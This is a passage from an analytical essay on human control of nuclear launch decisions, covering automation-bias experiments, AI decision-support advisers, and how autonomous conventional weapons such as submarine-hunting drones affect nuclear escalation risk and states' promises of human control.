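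Critics can consistently oppose both nuclear weapons and their automation, and prefer that a human controls the weapons until they are abolished. A strike on a remote missile base would also kill far fewer people than one on a capital, so the legal questions about civilians and proportionate force still matter. However, a programmed system could include small responses as well as large ones, so this point supports human control mainly when events do not fit the program.

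The harder problem for Sauer's principle is that it applies regardless of how well officers and machines perform. Suppose that officers would launch by mistake once in 1,000 years and a machine once in 10,000. Read strictly, the principle would favour the officers, although they would launch by mistake ten times as often. Most people who might die in the war would presumably prefer the machine. The argument from dignity is therefore too weak to justify excluding a machine that is known to be much safer. It is stronger when the two are about equally safe, or when nobody can tell which is safer. Governments cannot tell now, because they cannot test a launch system on real attacks.

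The argument from accountability is less vulnerable to the objection about the bomb, because it does not depend on how the victims die or whether anyone thought about them. The reason to hold someone accountable for a decision grows stronger with the number of people it might kill.

### Johnson's warning about decision support

Both arguments require more than a person's presence. That person can show mercy only if they actually consider the decision, and it is unfair to blame people for a decision they had no real power to change. Nominal approval may even make accountability worse, because it allows the blame to fall on someone who did not decide.

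Johnson argues that software could reduce people to this role without anyone intending it. He thinks decision-support systems will destabilise relations between nuclear states if they replace human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition. He worries most about military planners who come to see such systems as a cure for the failings of human judgment. He writes in the abstract that this substitution "will be fundamentally destabilizing", but later in the article that the tools "are not necessarily destabilizing". The second claim is easier to defend because it makes the harm depend on how people use the tools.

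The substitution could happen gradually. A program might begin with a modest job, such as sorting satellite images. Its selections affect what commanders believe about the enemy, so it influences decisions about nuclear weapons even though nobody gave it authority over those decisions. Johnson notes that the US government promised in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review to pursue this kind of technology to make strategic decisions faster and more effective.

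Empathy matters because the same military move can come from aggression or fear, and people try to tell which by imagining themselves in the other leader's position. Johnson thinks an algorithm pursuing preset goals could miss a wish to avoid conflict.

He also suggests that the main danger may be false confidence. Uncertainty makes planners careful, and a program that seems able to predict the enemy's next move may remove that caution. One of his examples is RAID, a DARPA program for predicting an enemy force's goals, movements and possibly even emotions up to five hours ahead. In tests between 2004 and 2008, it was faster and more accurate than human planners. An officer who had watched those tests would have good reason to trust RAID in a ground battle, but the tests are little evidence that a similar program could predict what a president will do in a nuclear crisis, which has far fewer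 precedents.

Human judgment is flawed in some respects. Johnson acknowledges that people persist with failing plans because of what they have already invested in them, and that groups often suppress dissent. He lists several ways AI could help, including defending command networks against cyberattack and reducing errors caused by fatigue or repetitive work. He has no evidence comparing people who make nuclear decisions with AI support to people who make them without it, which he would need to show that the support does more harm than good. His case rests mainly on psychological research about how people treat machines.

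### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can cause errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, for example by ordering a launch because of a false alarm. It can also cause errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and may overlook other signs of an attack.

According to Johnson, people are slow to trust information from algorithms, but their trust grows as the algorithms prove reliable, and it can persist despite evidence that the machine is wrong. People may also treat a machine as a teammate, or as an authority whose instructions they should follow. People tend to make less effort when they share a task with others, which psychologists call "social loafing", and Johnson reports a similar effect when they share one with a machine. A person checking a machine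 may therefore provide much less than a full second check. He concludes that putting a human in the loop does not appear to cure automation bias, though he mentions research in which people who had received training on it made fewer errors of some kinds.

More reliable automation can make these errors more common. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported significantly more of them when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The operators of a nuclear warning system that had worked perfectly for twenty years might therefore be poorly prepared for the day it failed.

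Both too much and too little trust in machines have led to deaths in conventional war. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq fired on friendly aircraft, and Johnson notes that Army investigators found that automation bias was one cause. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgment. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

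### An experiment in nine countries

In the largest experiment on the subject, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, the United States and several American allies. In a task that did not involve nuclear weapons, participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's.

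Participants began with five untimed practice rounds and learned whether their answers were right. In the ten real rounds they had seven or ten seconds to answer, and part of the aircraft was hard to see. In most rounds, a supposed team member then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was correct.

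People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the likelihood of a change depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The likelihood was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Familiarity alone made a larger difference, with 19 per cent for the least familiar, 29 per cent for those in the middle and 22 per cent for the most familiar.

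Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. Someone who knows nothing about AI may distrust it, someone who has read about it in the news may be impressed without knowing its limits, and an expert knows when to check it.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than these figures suggest. Changing an answer is not a mistake if the advice is better than one's own judgment. Participants got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right on average, on a question with two possible answers, so many were close to guessing, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by accepting advice. The advice was wrong about half the time, but participants could not know that, and in some rounds the researchers told them that the adviser was well tested.

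There is also less evidence about experts. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so there can't have been many people near the top of the scale. The whole curve also spans only nine percentage points. These results don't show that a government could solve the problem by choosing officers who know a lot about AI.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. They concentrated on the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

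| AI advice in the easier rounds | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on bad advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, in rounds with bad advice only, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer after correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were therefore less than half as likely to follow bad advice. They also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been tested, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it had and 4.6 per cent when it had not. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

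The bottom row, which Kahn and colleagues treat as a measure of algorithm aversion, probably exaggerates how often people rejected good advice. Given the experiment's design, the public sample should have had about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice. The study counts 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the participant. A participant who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. Counting this way would also make the figures for bad advice too low, because people who were already wrong could not change to the wrong answer.

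Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent during practice compared with 52 per cent for the public, although the adjusted figures account for this. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Neither experiment shows how a president would behave. A survey participant who misidentifies an aircraft suffers no consequences, whereas a president would have millions of lives at stake, along with advisers and somewhat more time. Horowitz and Kahn mention research in which people trusted algorithms less as the stakes rose, which would make automation bias less likely in a nuclear crisis. But presidents have not had a cadet's training, and even the cadets accepted about one in twelve of the bad recommendations that they could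 have recognized as wrong.

### An AI adviser for a leader

Participants in RAND's 2017 workshops discussed an AI that would advise leaders on escalation but have no connection to the launchers. Geist and Lohn thought such an adviser could plausibly exist by 2040, at least for some parts of the decision. If it proved effective, they wrote, it could make war less likely by reducing human error and providing "radical transparency", which could lower the risk of miscalculation. An adviser might, for example, let officials examine the evidence and assumptions behind its assessment that an enemy exercise was harmless.

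They also reported a concern that a government might adopt the adviser before it was robust or anyone understood its limits. Keeping the adviser separate from the launchers would not protect it from hacking or false data. An enemy who could not break into the launch system might still manipulate the adviser, and a person with full authority would then approve the result. If the adviser were built on a language model, its advice could also change with the wording of the prompt, as happened in the simulated crises.

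Some workshop participants wanted to keep the tasks of such advisers under strictly human control, while others thought this unrealistic. Rickli considers a fully automated launch unlikely, and far less likely than an accidental escalation after an algorithm supplies incorrect information. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz worries that a future Petrov might defer to the machine and be less inclined to suspect an error. In his 2019 chapter for SIPRI, however, he suggested that people and machines might work best together if training and doctrine guard against automation bias.

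A program that recommends a strike encourages the leader to approve it. The leader has something to investigate if the program instead lists innocent explanations for a warning and the evidence that would confirm or rule out each one. According to Kahn and colleagues, research on automation bias has found that the most effective designs encourage people to examine a machine's output critically and verify it independently. Having the program explain its output is not enough, because explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

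### Six minutes and a recommendation

Johnson reports that operators at NORAD have less than three minutes to assess and confirm the first signs of an attack. Suppose the leader of an invented country then has six minutes to decide.

- **0:00.** An aide connects the leader to an emergency call. The warning program reports an attack with 96 per cent confidence and recommends a strike on the enemy's missile bases.
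- **1:00.** The leader asks whether the report is right. The defence minister and two generals all say yes.
- **3:00.** The leader asks what will happen if they wait. A general reads out the program's forecast that most of the country's land-based missiles will be lost.
- **5:00.** The leader approves the strike.

The minister and the generals were all reading the same screen, so the apparent agreement of four people was not independent confirmation of the attack. The leader had the legal power to refuse and could have taken another minute, but nobody offered any reason for doubt. The 96 per cent may measure only how closely the sensor data match the attacks engineers used to train the program, rather than the chance that the attack is real.

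Suppose the country has a different procedure. At the start of the call, the leader hears from the satellite and radar crews, who have not seen the program's conclusion. The satellites show twelve launches, but the radars, which should have found the missiles by now, show nothing. At two minutes, an officer whose job is to argue that the alarm is false points out that engineers updated the satellite software that morning. The leader hears the program's recommendation only after this. At four minutes, the leader asks whether the submarines could still retaliate in an hour, learns that they could, and decides not to launch.

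Both leaders have six minutes and the same formal authority. One way to measure the difference is to compare how often each would approve a strike after a real warning and after a false one:

odds that the attack is real after approval = odds before approval × (chance of approving after a real warning ÷ chance of approving after a false one).

Suppose that half of the program's warnings are real, so the odds before approval are even.

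| Leader | Approves after a real warning | Approves after a false warning | Chance that an approved strike answers a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears only the program's conclusion | 98% | 95% | about 51% |
| Hears independent evidence first | 90% | 5% | about 95% |

The leader who hears only the program's conclusion adds almost nothing to its judgment. If that leader were equally likely to approve a strike after a real warning and a false one, the approval would be no more useful than a light that came on after every warning. The better-informed leader would decline to launch after one real warning in ten, but would approve far fewer mistaken strikes.

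These numbers are invented, but a government could estimate its own by running exercises that mix simulated attacks with false alarms. The leader would have to take part without being told which were which. If the leader approved nearly every strike the program recommended, officials would have good reason to doubt that a human was in control.

### What would make approval real

A person's approval counts as a decision only if that person has enough time, independent evidence and the ability to refuse, and if the procedure launches nothing by default.

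A leader needs enough time to ask a question and get an answer from someone who has checked. Six minutes is enough for two or three prepared questions but not for an investigation. The no-first-use promises and lower alert status that Sauer recommends would give the leader more time to examine a warning. Faster software would help only if the government gave the leader the minutes saved instead of using them to shorten the procedure.

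Independent evidence is evidence that has not passed through the program making the recommendation, such as a report from a separate radar crew or a phone call to the enemy's leader. Human advisers are independent only if they have seen something besides the program's output. It is best if they see it before they learn the program's conclusion, because contrary evidence is harder to notice once people know what a trusted system recommends.

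A legal right to refuse is not enough if nobody feels able to use it. Officers may fear for their careers, and a leader may hesitate to overrule a system that has never been wrong. Official procedures can also discourage refusal. Kahn and colleagues point out that an armed force could instruct its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with the commanders who wrote the instruction, and an officer who followed it would not be showing automation bias. Officials could test whether refusal is possible in practice by checking whether anyone has refused in an exercise and what happened to them afterwards.

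Finally, nothing should launch if the leader is undecided when time runs out. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame others less for harm caused by inaction than for equal harm caused by action. A leader who expects to be judged this way may be reluctant to act when in doubt. That reluctance makes a launch less likely if it requires an order, but more likely if the missiles will fire unless somebody stops them.

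These conditions would make prompt retaliation less certain. An enemy who knew that the leader required independent evidence might attack the sensors that supplied it, and a leader who waited for confirmation might lose missiles. States without a secure second-strike capability would find these risks hardest to accept, and might be tempted to shorten the checks until the leader had almost nothing left to decide.

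## Whether conventional warfare can be studied separately

A leader who has time, independent evidence and the power to refuse still has to decide whether to launch in whatever situation a conventional war has created. Autonomous weapons could help to create that situation without playing any part in a launch order. Two claims are therefore distinct. Exclusion is the claim that no machine should decide to use nuclear weapons. Separation is the claim that, because almost everyone accepts exclusion, people who study autonomous drones, vehicles and submarines can leave nuclear weapons out of their research.

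Even if a rule keeps autonomous systems out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, their use in a conventional war could change how likely a leader is to order a nuclear strike. If it does, conventional warfare cannot be studied separately from nuclear risk.

### Reasons for dividing the work

A mistake by an autonomous drone would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch. A drone that picks the wrong target may kill a family, but its owner can ground the rest of the fleet the same day. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz warn against treating all military AI as equally risky. They consider automating conventional drones much less risky than automating nuclear weapons because drones are far less destructive. They expect states to buy millions of drones, which would be hard to manage without AI, and they think autonomy, with safeguards, would make drones less vulnerable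 to jamming.

Governments also disagree much more about conventional weapons that choose their own targets than about automatic nuclear launch. Hardly anyone except Lowther and McGiffin defends automatic nuclear launch, although by June 2025 only just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said that they would keep human control, according to SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*. *Warfare* (2026) notes that many countries support a ban on the conventional weapons while others oppose one, and favours reasonable limits on use over a ban in advance.

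Armed forces already use autonomous conventional weapons, so researchers can observe them. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries. Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area, find a target and crash into it. Turkey's Kargu-2, which appeared on battlefields in Libya, can pick out individual people by facial recognition.

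Frequent use lets armies measure errors. If a drone flew 30,000 missions without attacking a wrong target, its owner could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1 in 10,000. An army might fly that many missions in a single war, whereas testing a nuclear warning system to the same standard would take decades. But outsiders may never see the results. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what the targeting software can do and whether anyone has used it without human oversight.

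Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept more autonomy in conventional weapons than in nuclear ones. A researcher who wants to influence what armed forces build in the next few years therefore has good reason to focus on conventional weapons.

This justifies some division of labour. It also supports exclusion, since a government can reasonably tolerate errors in a drone that it could not tolerate in a launch system. But the drone may still affect nuclear risk.

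### A study of drones and the cost of war

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who work at Harvard and MIT, wrote mainly for other machine learning researchers. Their argument is about the political cost of war:

1. Armies are replacing soldiers with machines, so an attacker loses fewer of its own people.
2. The deaths of a country's own soldiers are a large part of what makes a war politically costly at home.
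3. A government that risks fewer soldiers will therefore find it easier to start a war or widen one.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues deliberately assume that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. Better engineering then makes the problem worse, because more capable machines replace more soldiers. A strong state could invade a weak one with less opposition at home, and the weak state, unable to inflict casualties on the battlefield, might turn to terrorism. Between states of similar strength, they expect more "low intensity" conflicts, any of which could grow into a larger war.

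Their main remedy is to keep people on the battlefield. They argue that manufacturers should not design weapons to operate without friendly troops nearby, and that armies should not field units made up entirely of machines. They also want experts to agree on levels of autonomy and on which need regulation, and governments to be more open about what their weapons do. The second premise is plausible, but the paper does not measure how much casualties restrain leaders compared with other factors, such as the fear of defeat or the expense of the war.

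Simmons-Edler and colleagues more or less take the exclusion of nuclear weapons for granted, and don't argue for studying conventional warfare separately. They explicitly omit weapons in outer space, because too little information is public, and cyber warfare, because it is a complex subject with distinct effects. They do not list nuclear weapons among these omissions, but they do not analyse them either. Nuclear weapons appear mostly in comparisons and examples, such as a mention of Rivera and colleagues' war games. The paper comes closest to a justification in its recommendations, where Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that there is "(hopefully) wide consensus" against handing nuclear arsenals to fully autonomous systems, but that anything less dangerous seems to be under consideration.

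Its references include an article Edward Geist wrote alone in 2016 about managing the AI arms race, but not his paper with Lohn on nuclear war. It cites a 2020 article by James Johnson on drone swarms and escalation to support a general point about revolutionary military technology. It cites the 2015 working paper that Horowitz wrote with Scharre as a source on an Israeli loitering munition. It does not cite Sauer.

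This matters because, besides wars against weak states, the paper's argument covers states of similar strength, which include the United States, Russia and China. Suppose nuclear-armed states fight one small war with each other per decade, and each war has a 1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use. If autonomous weapons made these wars three times as common, the chance of nuclear use over a decade would rise to about 3 per cent, even if the autonomous weapons had no connection to nuclear weapons.

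The increase would disappear only if each war also became about a third as dangerous. That is possible, because a government that has lost ten drones but no soldiers may find it easier not to retaliate. Whether wars that kill fewer soldiers are also less likely to turn nuclear is an open question, and researchers cannot answer it if they leave nuclear weapons out of the study.

### Finding submarines

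A conventional weapon that can find missile submarines or mobile launchers directly affects nuclear strategy, because a second strike depends on keeping them hidden. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe one such weapon in their survey, an uncrewed Israeli submarine called BlueWhale that hunts other submarines. It can operate for two to four weeks and has taken part in NATO exercises.

*Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) calls missile submarines the backbone of nuclear deterrence and says that a submarine is usually "relatively defenseless" once the enemy knows its location. It revisits the idea of finding them by detecting the antineutrinos their reactors emit. A Cold War study of this method in the open ocean reached a rather negative conclusion. Navies still search mainly by sound.

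Horowitz and colleagues doubt that cheap autonomous vehicles will make submarines easy to detect in the oceans. An attacker has to complete four steps to destroy a missile submarine, which together can take hours or days.

- **Detect it.** Small vehicles carry sensors with a short range, so even a modest area would need a great many of them.
- **Classify it.** The attacker has to be confident that the contact is a missile submarine.
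- **Localise it.** The vehicles must keep track of the submarine, but their batteries run down. Gliders that draw energy from temperature differences in the water last much longer but are too slow to follow it.
- **Engage it.** An armed ship or aircraft has to come within range before the submarine slips away.

The vehicles also have to share what they find. Underwater messages travel only short distances and carry little data, so the vehicles would probably need relays on the surface or in the air, which the submarine's navy can jam. It can also use decoys or destroy the vehicles.

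Horowitz and colleagues reject the claim that a submarine is open to instant attack once an enemy has found it. The submarine could still be called defenceless, because it may have little protection against an armed aircraft overhead even if it has hours to escape before one arrives.

A disarming strike would also have to succeed against every submarine at sea. Suppose there are four, and that destroying each takes four steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of success. The attacker's chance of succeeding at all 16 steps is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per step, there is a 15 per cent chance that at least one submarine survives. A single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities, so no sane leader would find these odds attractive.

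Narrow passages are easier to watch for submarines than the open ocean. According to Horowitz and colleagues, only Chinese and British missile submarines have to go through such passages to threaten their main targets. China also has mobile missiles on land that can reach the same targets, and watching the waters around Ireland for British submarines would probably still take many sensors.

### Finding mobile missiles

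The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making nuclear forces on land easier to destroy. In their scenario, satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes and drones provide additional surveillance. Horowitz and colleagues object that this assumes the attacker's sensors work undisturbed, which fits a surprise attack better than an escalating war. The attacker would have to find and follow every launcher at once while the crews tried to hide.

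Geist and Lohn show that the weapons needed to attack a launcher depend heavily on how far away they are fired. An attacker using ballistic missiles needs several warheads to cover one launcher, but one or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could do the same job. If the flight took only a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough.

A conventional strike of this kind would be especially destabilising, because a leader could threaten it much more plausibly than a nuclear attack. Geist and Lohn describe three ways the threat could lead to nuclear war. The other side might fire its missiles before it lost them, it might retaliate after a strike that failed to destroy them all, or the crisis might cause an accidental launch. The attacker would also have to act quickly, because the launchers would be vulnerable for only minutes at a time.

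### Why belief can be enough

Even if technical obstacles prevent autonomous vehicles from finding all the submarines and launchers, nuclear strategists still have reason to consider the vehicles. Geist and Lohn explain that a government decides how to protect its forces according to what it thinks the enemy can do, so a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing".

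It matters both whether the state that owns the system trusts it and whether the state whose forces it tracks feels safe from it. The two states may judge the system differently.

| | The tracked state feels safe | The tracked state feels exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **The owner doubts the system** | Little changes | The tracked state prepares for a strike that the owner does not intend |
| **The owner trusts the system** | The owner may attempt a strike that it would not otherwise risk | The owner is tempted to strike, and the tracked state to fire first |

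The system's effectiveness makes no difference until somebody acts. Geist and Lohn suggest that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that works. A likely reason is that it could tempt its owner to attack but fail to prevent retaliation.

Horowitz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but are more sceptical about the technology. They warn that leaders who believe, rightly or wrongly, that their deterrent is at risk may put their forces on higher alert or delegate launch authority. A state could also automate retaliation for the same reason, so a submarine-hunting programme could help lead a rival to build an autonomous nuclear response system even if the programme failed.

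Outsiders cannot easily correct such beliefs, because experts disagree. At RAND's San Francisco workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could let a state track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought the enemy would be able to fool the software. A government that heard both views would probably plan as if its own forces could be tracked.

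The fear has some basis. In the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile launchers. Geist and Lohn describe a more recent version of the problem, in which the United States wants to be able to track the launchers of a minor nuclear power, and Russia and China fear that the same technology could later threaten theirs.

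How exposed a state feels depends partly on its arsenal. SIPRI expects large and varied nuclear forces to remain fairly secure in the near term, while the smaller forces of India, North Korea and Pakistan may become more vulnerable. It also thinks China's nuclear build-up is probably partly a response to worries about American conventional weapons, which are likely to become more autonomous. If so, conventional autonomy can contribute to a nuclear arms race even in peacetime.

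### Forces that share bases, satellites and radios

Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, sensors or communications, so that conventional operations can threaten nuclear ones. In their SIPRI paper, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer draw on work by the nuclear policy scholar James Acton to analyse entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect conventional as well as nuclear attacks, and bombers that can carry nuclear weapons also practise sinking ships with conventional ones. Russia's Iskander launcher fires short-range missiles with either kind of warhead.

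An attack on a system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces can have a purely conventional purpose. A state that blinds a satellite may only want its conventional missiles to get through, but the satellite's owner also loses some of its warning of a nuclear attack. SIPRI gives the example of a sophisticated AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system of this kind. The victim might respond as though the attack were aimed at its nuclear deterrent.

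According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 puts more emphasis on air attacks, explicitly including drones, as a possible reason for nuclear use. Even so, Russia did not respond to these strikes with nuclear weapons, which counts against the idea that any attack on a nuclear force will cause a nuclear war. But Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and could still retaliate after losing some bombers. North Korea, which has a much smaller arsenal, might react differently to losing a similar number of launchers.

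The choice of target was presumably deliberate in these cases. Horowitz and colleagues worry more about accidents, such as an autonomous weapon hitting a regional command post that is also part of the nuclear command network. Autonomous cyber weapons might also "stumble into" sensitive military networks. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, searches an area for radars whose exact positions its operators do not know in advance. If its target list were badly drawn up, a drone of that type could attack a radar that warns of nuclear missiles, even if its sensors and software worked as intended.

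Defending against tracking can make entanglement worse. Participants in RAND's third workshop suggested that a state could defeat an enemy's tracking system by attacking its sensors and communications instead of its AI. That might well work, but if the enemy also used those sensors to detect a nuclear attack, it would have reason to fear that one was coming.

### Decision time and the fear of losing

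Autonomy in conventional warfare can also affect a nuclear decision by changing how much time leaders have and how they understand the war. Machine-speed fighting is the extreme case, but SIPRI pays more attention to decision-support systems. It divides these into descriptive systems, which organise information, predictive systems, which estimate what will happen next, and prescriptive systems, which recommend what to do.

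Only prescriptive systems openly recommend escalation, but SIPRI argues that other kinds can also encourage it. A map that shows every enemy movement in red may make an ordinary exercise look threatening, and a predictive program may wrongly estimate that the enemy intends to attack. Officers may be using these tools to plan a conventional battle, but the same map and estimates can reach a leader who is considering nuclear weapons.

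The danger depends on what the leader can do with a mistaken estimate. Russia and the United States keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes. China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would need longer to act on a mistake and have more chance to discover it. SIPRI also notes that some leaders can order a launch alone, while others may need the agreement of a group. A study of the software alone would miss these differences.

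SIPRI's evidence about the software is weaker than its account of nuclear forces. SIPRI says Rivera and colleagues found that language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants did, but their experiment had no human participants. The argument about mistaken estimates does not depend on this comparison.

A state that expects to lose a conventional war may rely more on nuclear weapons, whatever software it uses. The United States did this in the 1950s, when it planned to use nuclear weapons to offset the larger conventional forces of the Soviet Union and its allies. Horowitz and colleagues fear that autonomous weapons could put other states at a similar conventional disadvantage. They quote Russian strategists who wrote in 2009 that robotic systems might one day achieve battlefield results comparable to those of nuclear weapons.

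Horowitz and colleagues also consider whether conventional autonomy could lower nuclear risk. Robotics and AI come largely from commercial companies and spread quickly, so weaker states may benefit most. A state that could defend itself with cheap drones would have less need to threaten nuclear war. Better processing of sensor data might also help leaders see that no surprise attack was under way. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that the overall effect of automation on nuclear stability remains to be seen. If conventional autonomy changes nuclear risk in either direction, the two cannot be studied separately.

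### An autonomous submarine hunt

In a hypothetical war between a large and a small nuclear state, the small state has six attack submarines at sea, which have been sinking the large state's supply ships. It also has two submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and some mobile launchers on land. The large state sends out uncrewed vessels to find the attack submarines. Its orders forbid attacks on missile submarines, and only its president can order the use of nuclear weapons.

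1. One vessel picks up a faint sound and reports it to the others through a relay on the surface.
2. The software compares the sound with recordings and labels the contact an attack submarine. It is actually a missile submarine.
3. Twelve vessels gather and follow it. The nearest armed aircraft is two hours away.
4. The submarine's crew hear the vessels and report that the enemy is following them.
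5. The small state's navy cannot reach its other missile submarine, because the large state is jamming a radio station that serves the whole fleet.
6. The small state's government fears that it is about to lose both submarines. It sends its mobile launchers out of their bases and gives their commanders authority to fire if the capital is destroyed.
7. The vessels' batteries run low, and they lose the submarine before the aircraft arrives.

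The search failed as a way of destroying submarines, for the reasons Horowitz and colleagues give, but it led a frightened government to delegate launch authority in the middle of a war. This happened even though machines were excluded from every nuclear decision. A report on the search that covered only the conventional war would list one wrong label, no shots fired and a need for better batteries, but would omit the delegation of launch authority.

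Now suppose that the large state solves the problem of distance by arming the vessels, and lets them attack anything that the software labels an attack submarine. Assume that the software always recognises attack submarines and recognises missile submarines 90 per cent of the time. If the vessels find all eight submarines, the software will on average label 97.5 per cent of them correctly. Despite this high average, the chance that it makes the error that matters most for nuclear risk, mistaking at least one of the two missile submarines for an attack submarine, is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent.

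Requiring a person to approve each torpedo would help if that person had better evidence than the software. It would not help with the events in the list, where nobody fired a torpedo and the alarm came from being followed. The large state could keep its vessels out of the areas where missile submarines patrol, but the small state's attack submarines could then hide there. The large state could announce that it was hunting only attack submarines, but the small state would have little reason to believe its enemy in wartime. Each choice trades a conventional advantage against a nuclear risk, so a navy that studied only the conventional side would misjudge these choices.

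### Where the line falls

Many questions about conventional autonomy do not involve nuclear weapons. Researchers can test whether a drone distinguishes a tank from a bus, or ask who is responsible when it does not, without mentioning deterrence. They can also study how autonomous weapons affect civilians, and whether universities should accept military money to develop them, a major concern for Simmons-Edler and colleagues. Even the political consequences of war can mostly be studied separately when neither side has nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

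Researchers cannot set nuclear use aside when a weapon can find, strike or blind part of a nuclear force, or when they ask whether autonomy makes war between nuclear states more likely, faster or harder for one side to survive. The type of weapon does not determine whether a question can be studied separately, since a drone that raises no nuclear question when it attacks a trench raises a serious one when it attacks a bomber base. A useful test is whether using the weapon could change what a nuclear-armed government believes about its own ability to retaliate.

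A study of drones can pass this test without becoming a study of nuclear strategy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could have listed nuclear escalation among the topics they left out, as they did with space and cyber warfare. A navy testing software for submarine searches could report the software's errors on missile submarines separately. Geist and Lohn suggest a verifiable agreement not to base weapons suited to a disarming strike within a certain distance of mobile launchers. Such an agreement would not require anyone to inspect software.

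Research on autonomous nuclear response also has to consider conventional warfare. Engineers can examine how such a system might misread a sensor without knowing anything about drones. But a system like the one Lowther and McGiffin propose would switch to automatic mode during a crisis, so the number of days on which it could launch by mistake would depend on how often conventional conflicts produced crises.

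## What states have promised and whether it can be checked

At least six of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. Their promises cover different parts of the process from warning to launch, and none includes a way for other governments to check compliance.

### The 2022 promise and American law

Britain, France and the United States made the most detailed promise in July 2022, when they committed to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (quoted in Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). The promise appeared in a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under this 1968 treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and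 five recognised nuclear powers agreed to negotiate disarmament.

"Informing" covers the warning data and advice that reach a leader, and "executing" covers sending the order and firing the missiles. A government that left a critical part of either job entirely to software would break the promise. But the three governments did not specify which actions are critical, so each can decide for itself. An official could argue that sorting satellite images is routine work, even though the program's selection affects what the president hears. The three governments also promised procedures that would give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis, but they set no minimum time.

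The United States repeated the 2022 promise in a preliminary declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it before inviting other states to endorse the final version that November. According to Su and colleagues, talks with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The removal did not cancel the original promise, and the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from the REAIM international summit on military AI, used the same words in September 2024. More than 60 countries endorsed the document, including Pakistan, but China, which attended the summit, did not.

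Congress has put a related principle into domestic law. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 states, as American policy, that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This clearly covers launch crews but covers the president's advisers much less clearly, because a program could shape the decision and still leave every later step to people. A statement of policy is also weaker than a ban on funding automatic launch equipment, because congressional auditors could enforce a ban by examining contracts.

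### What Biden and Xi agreed

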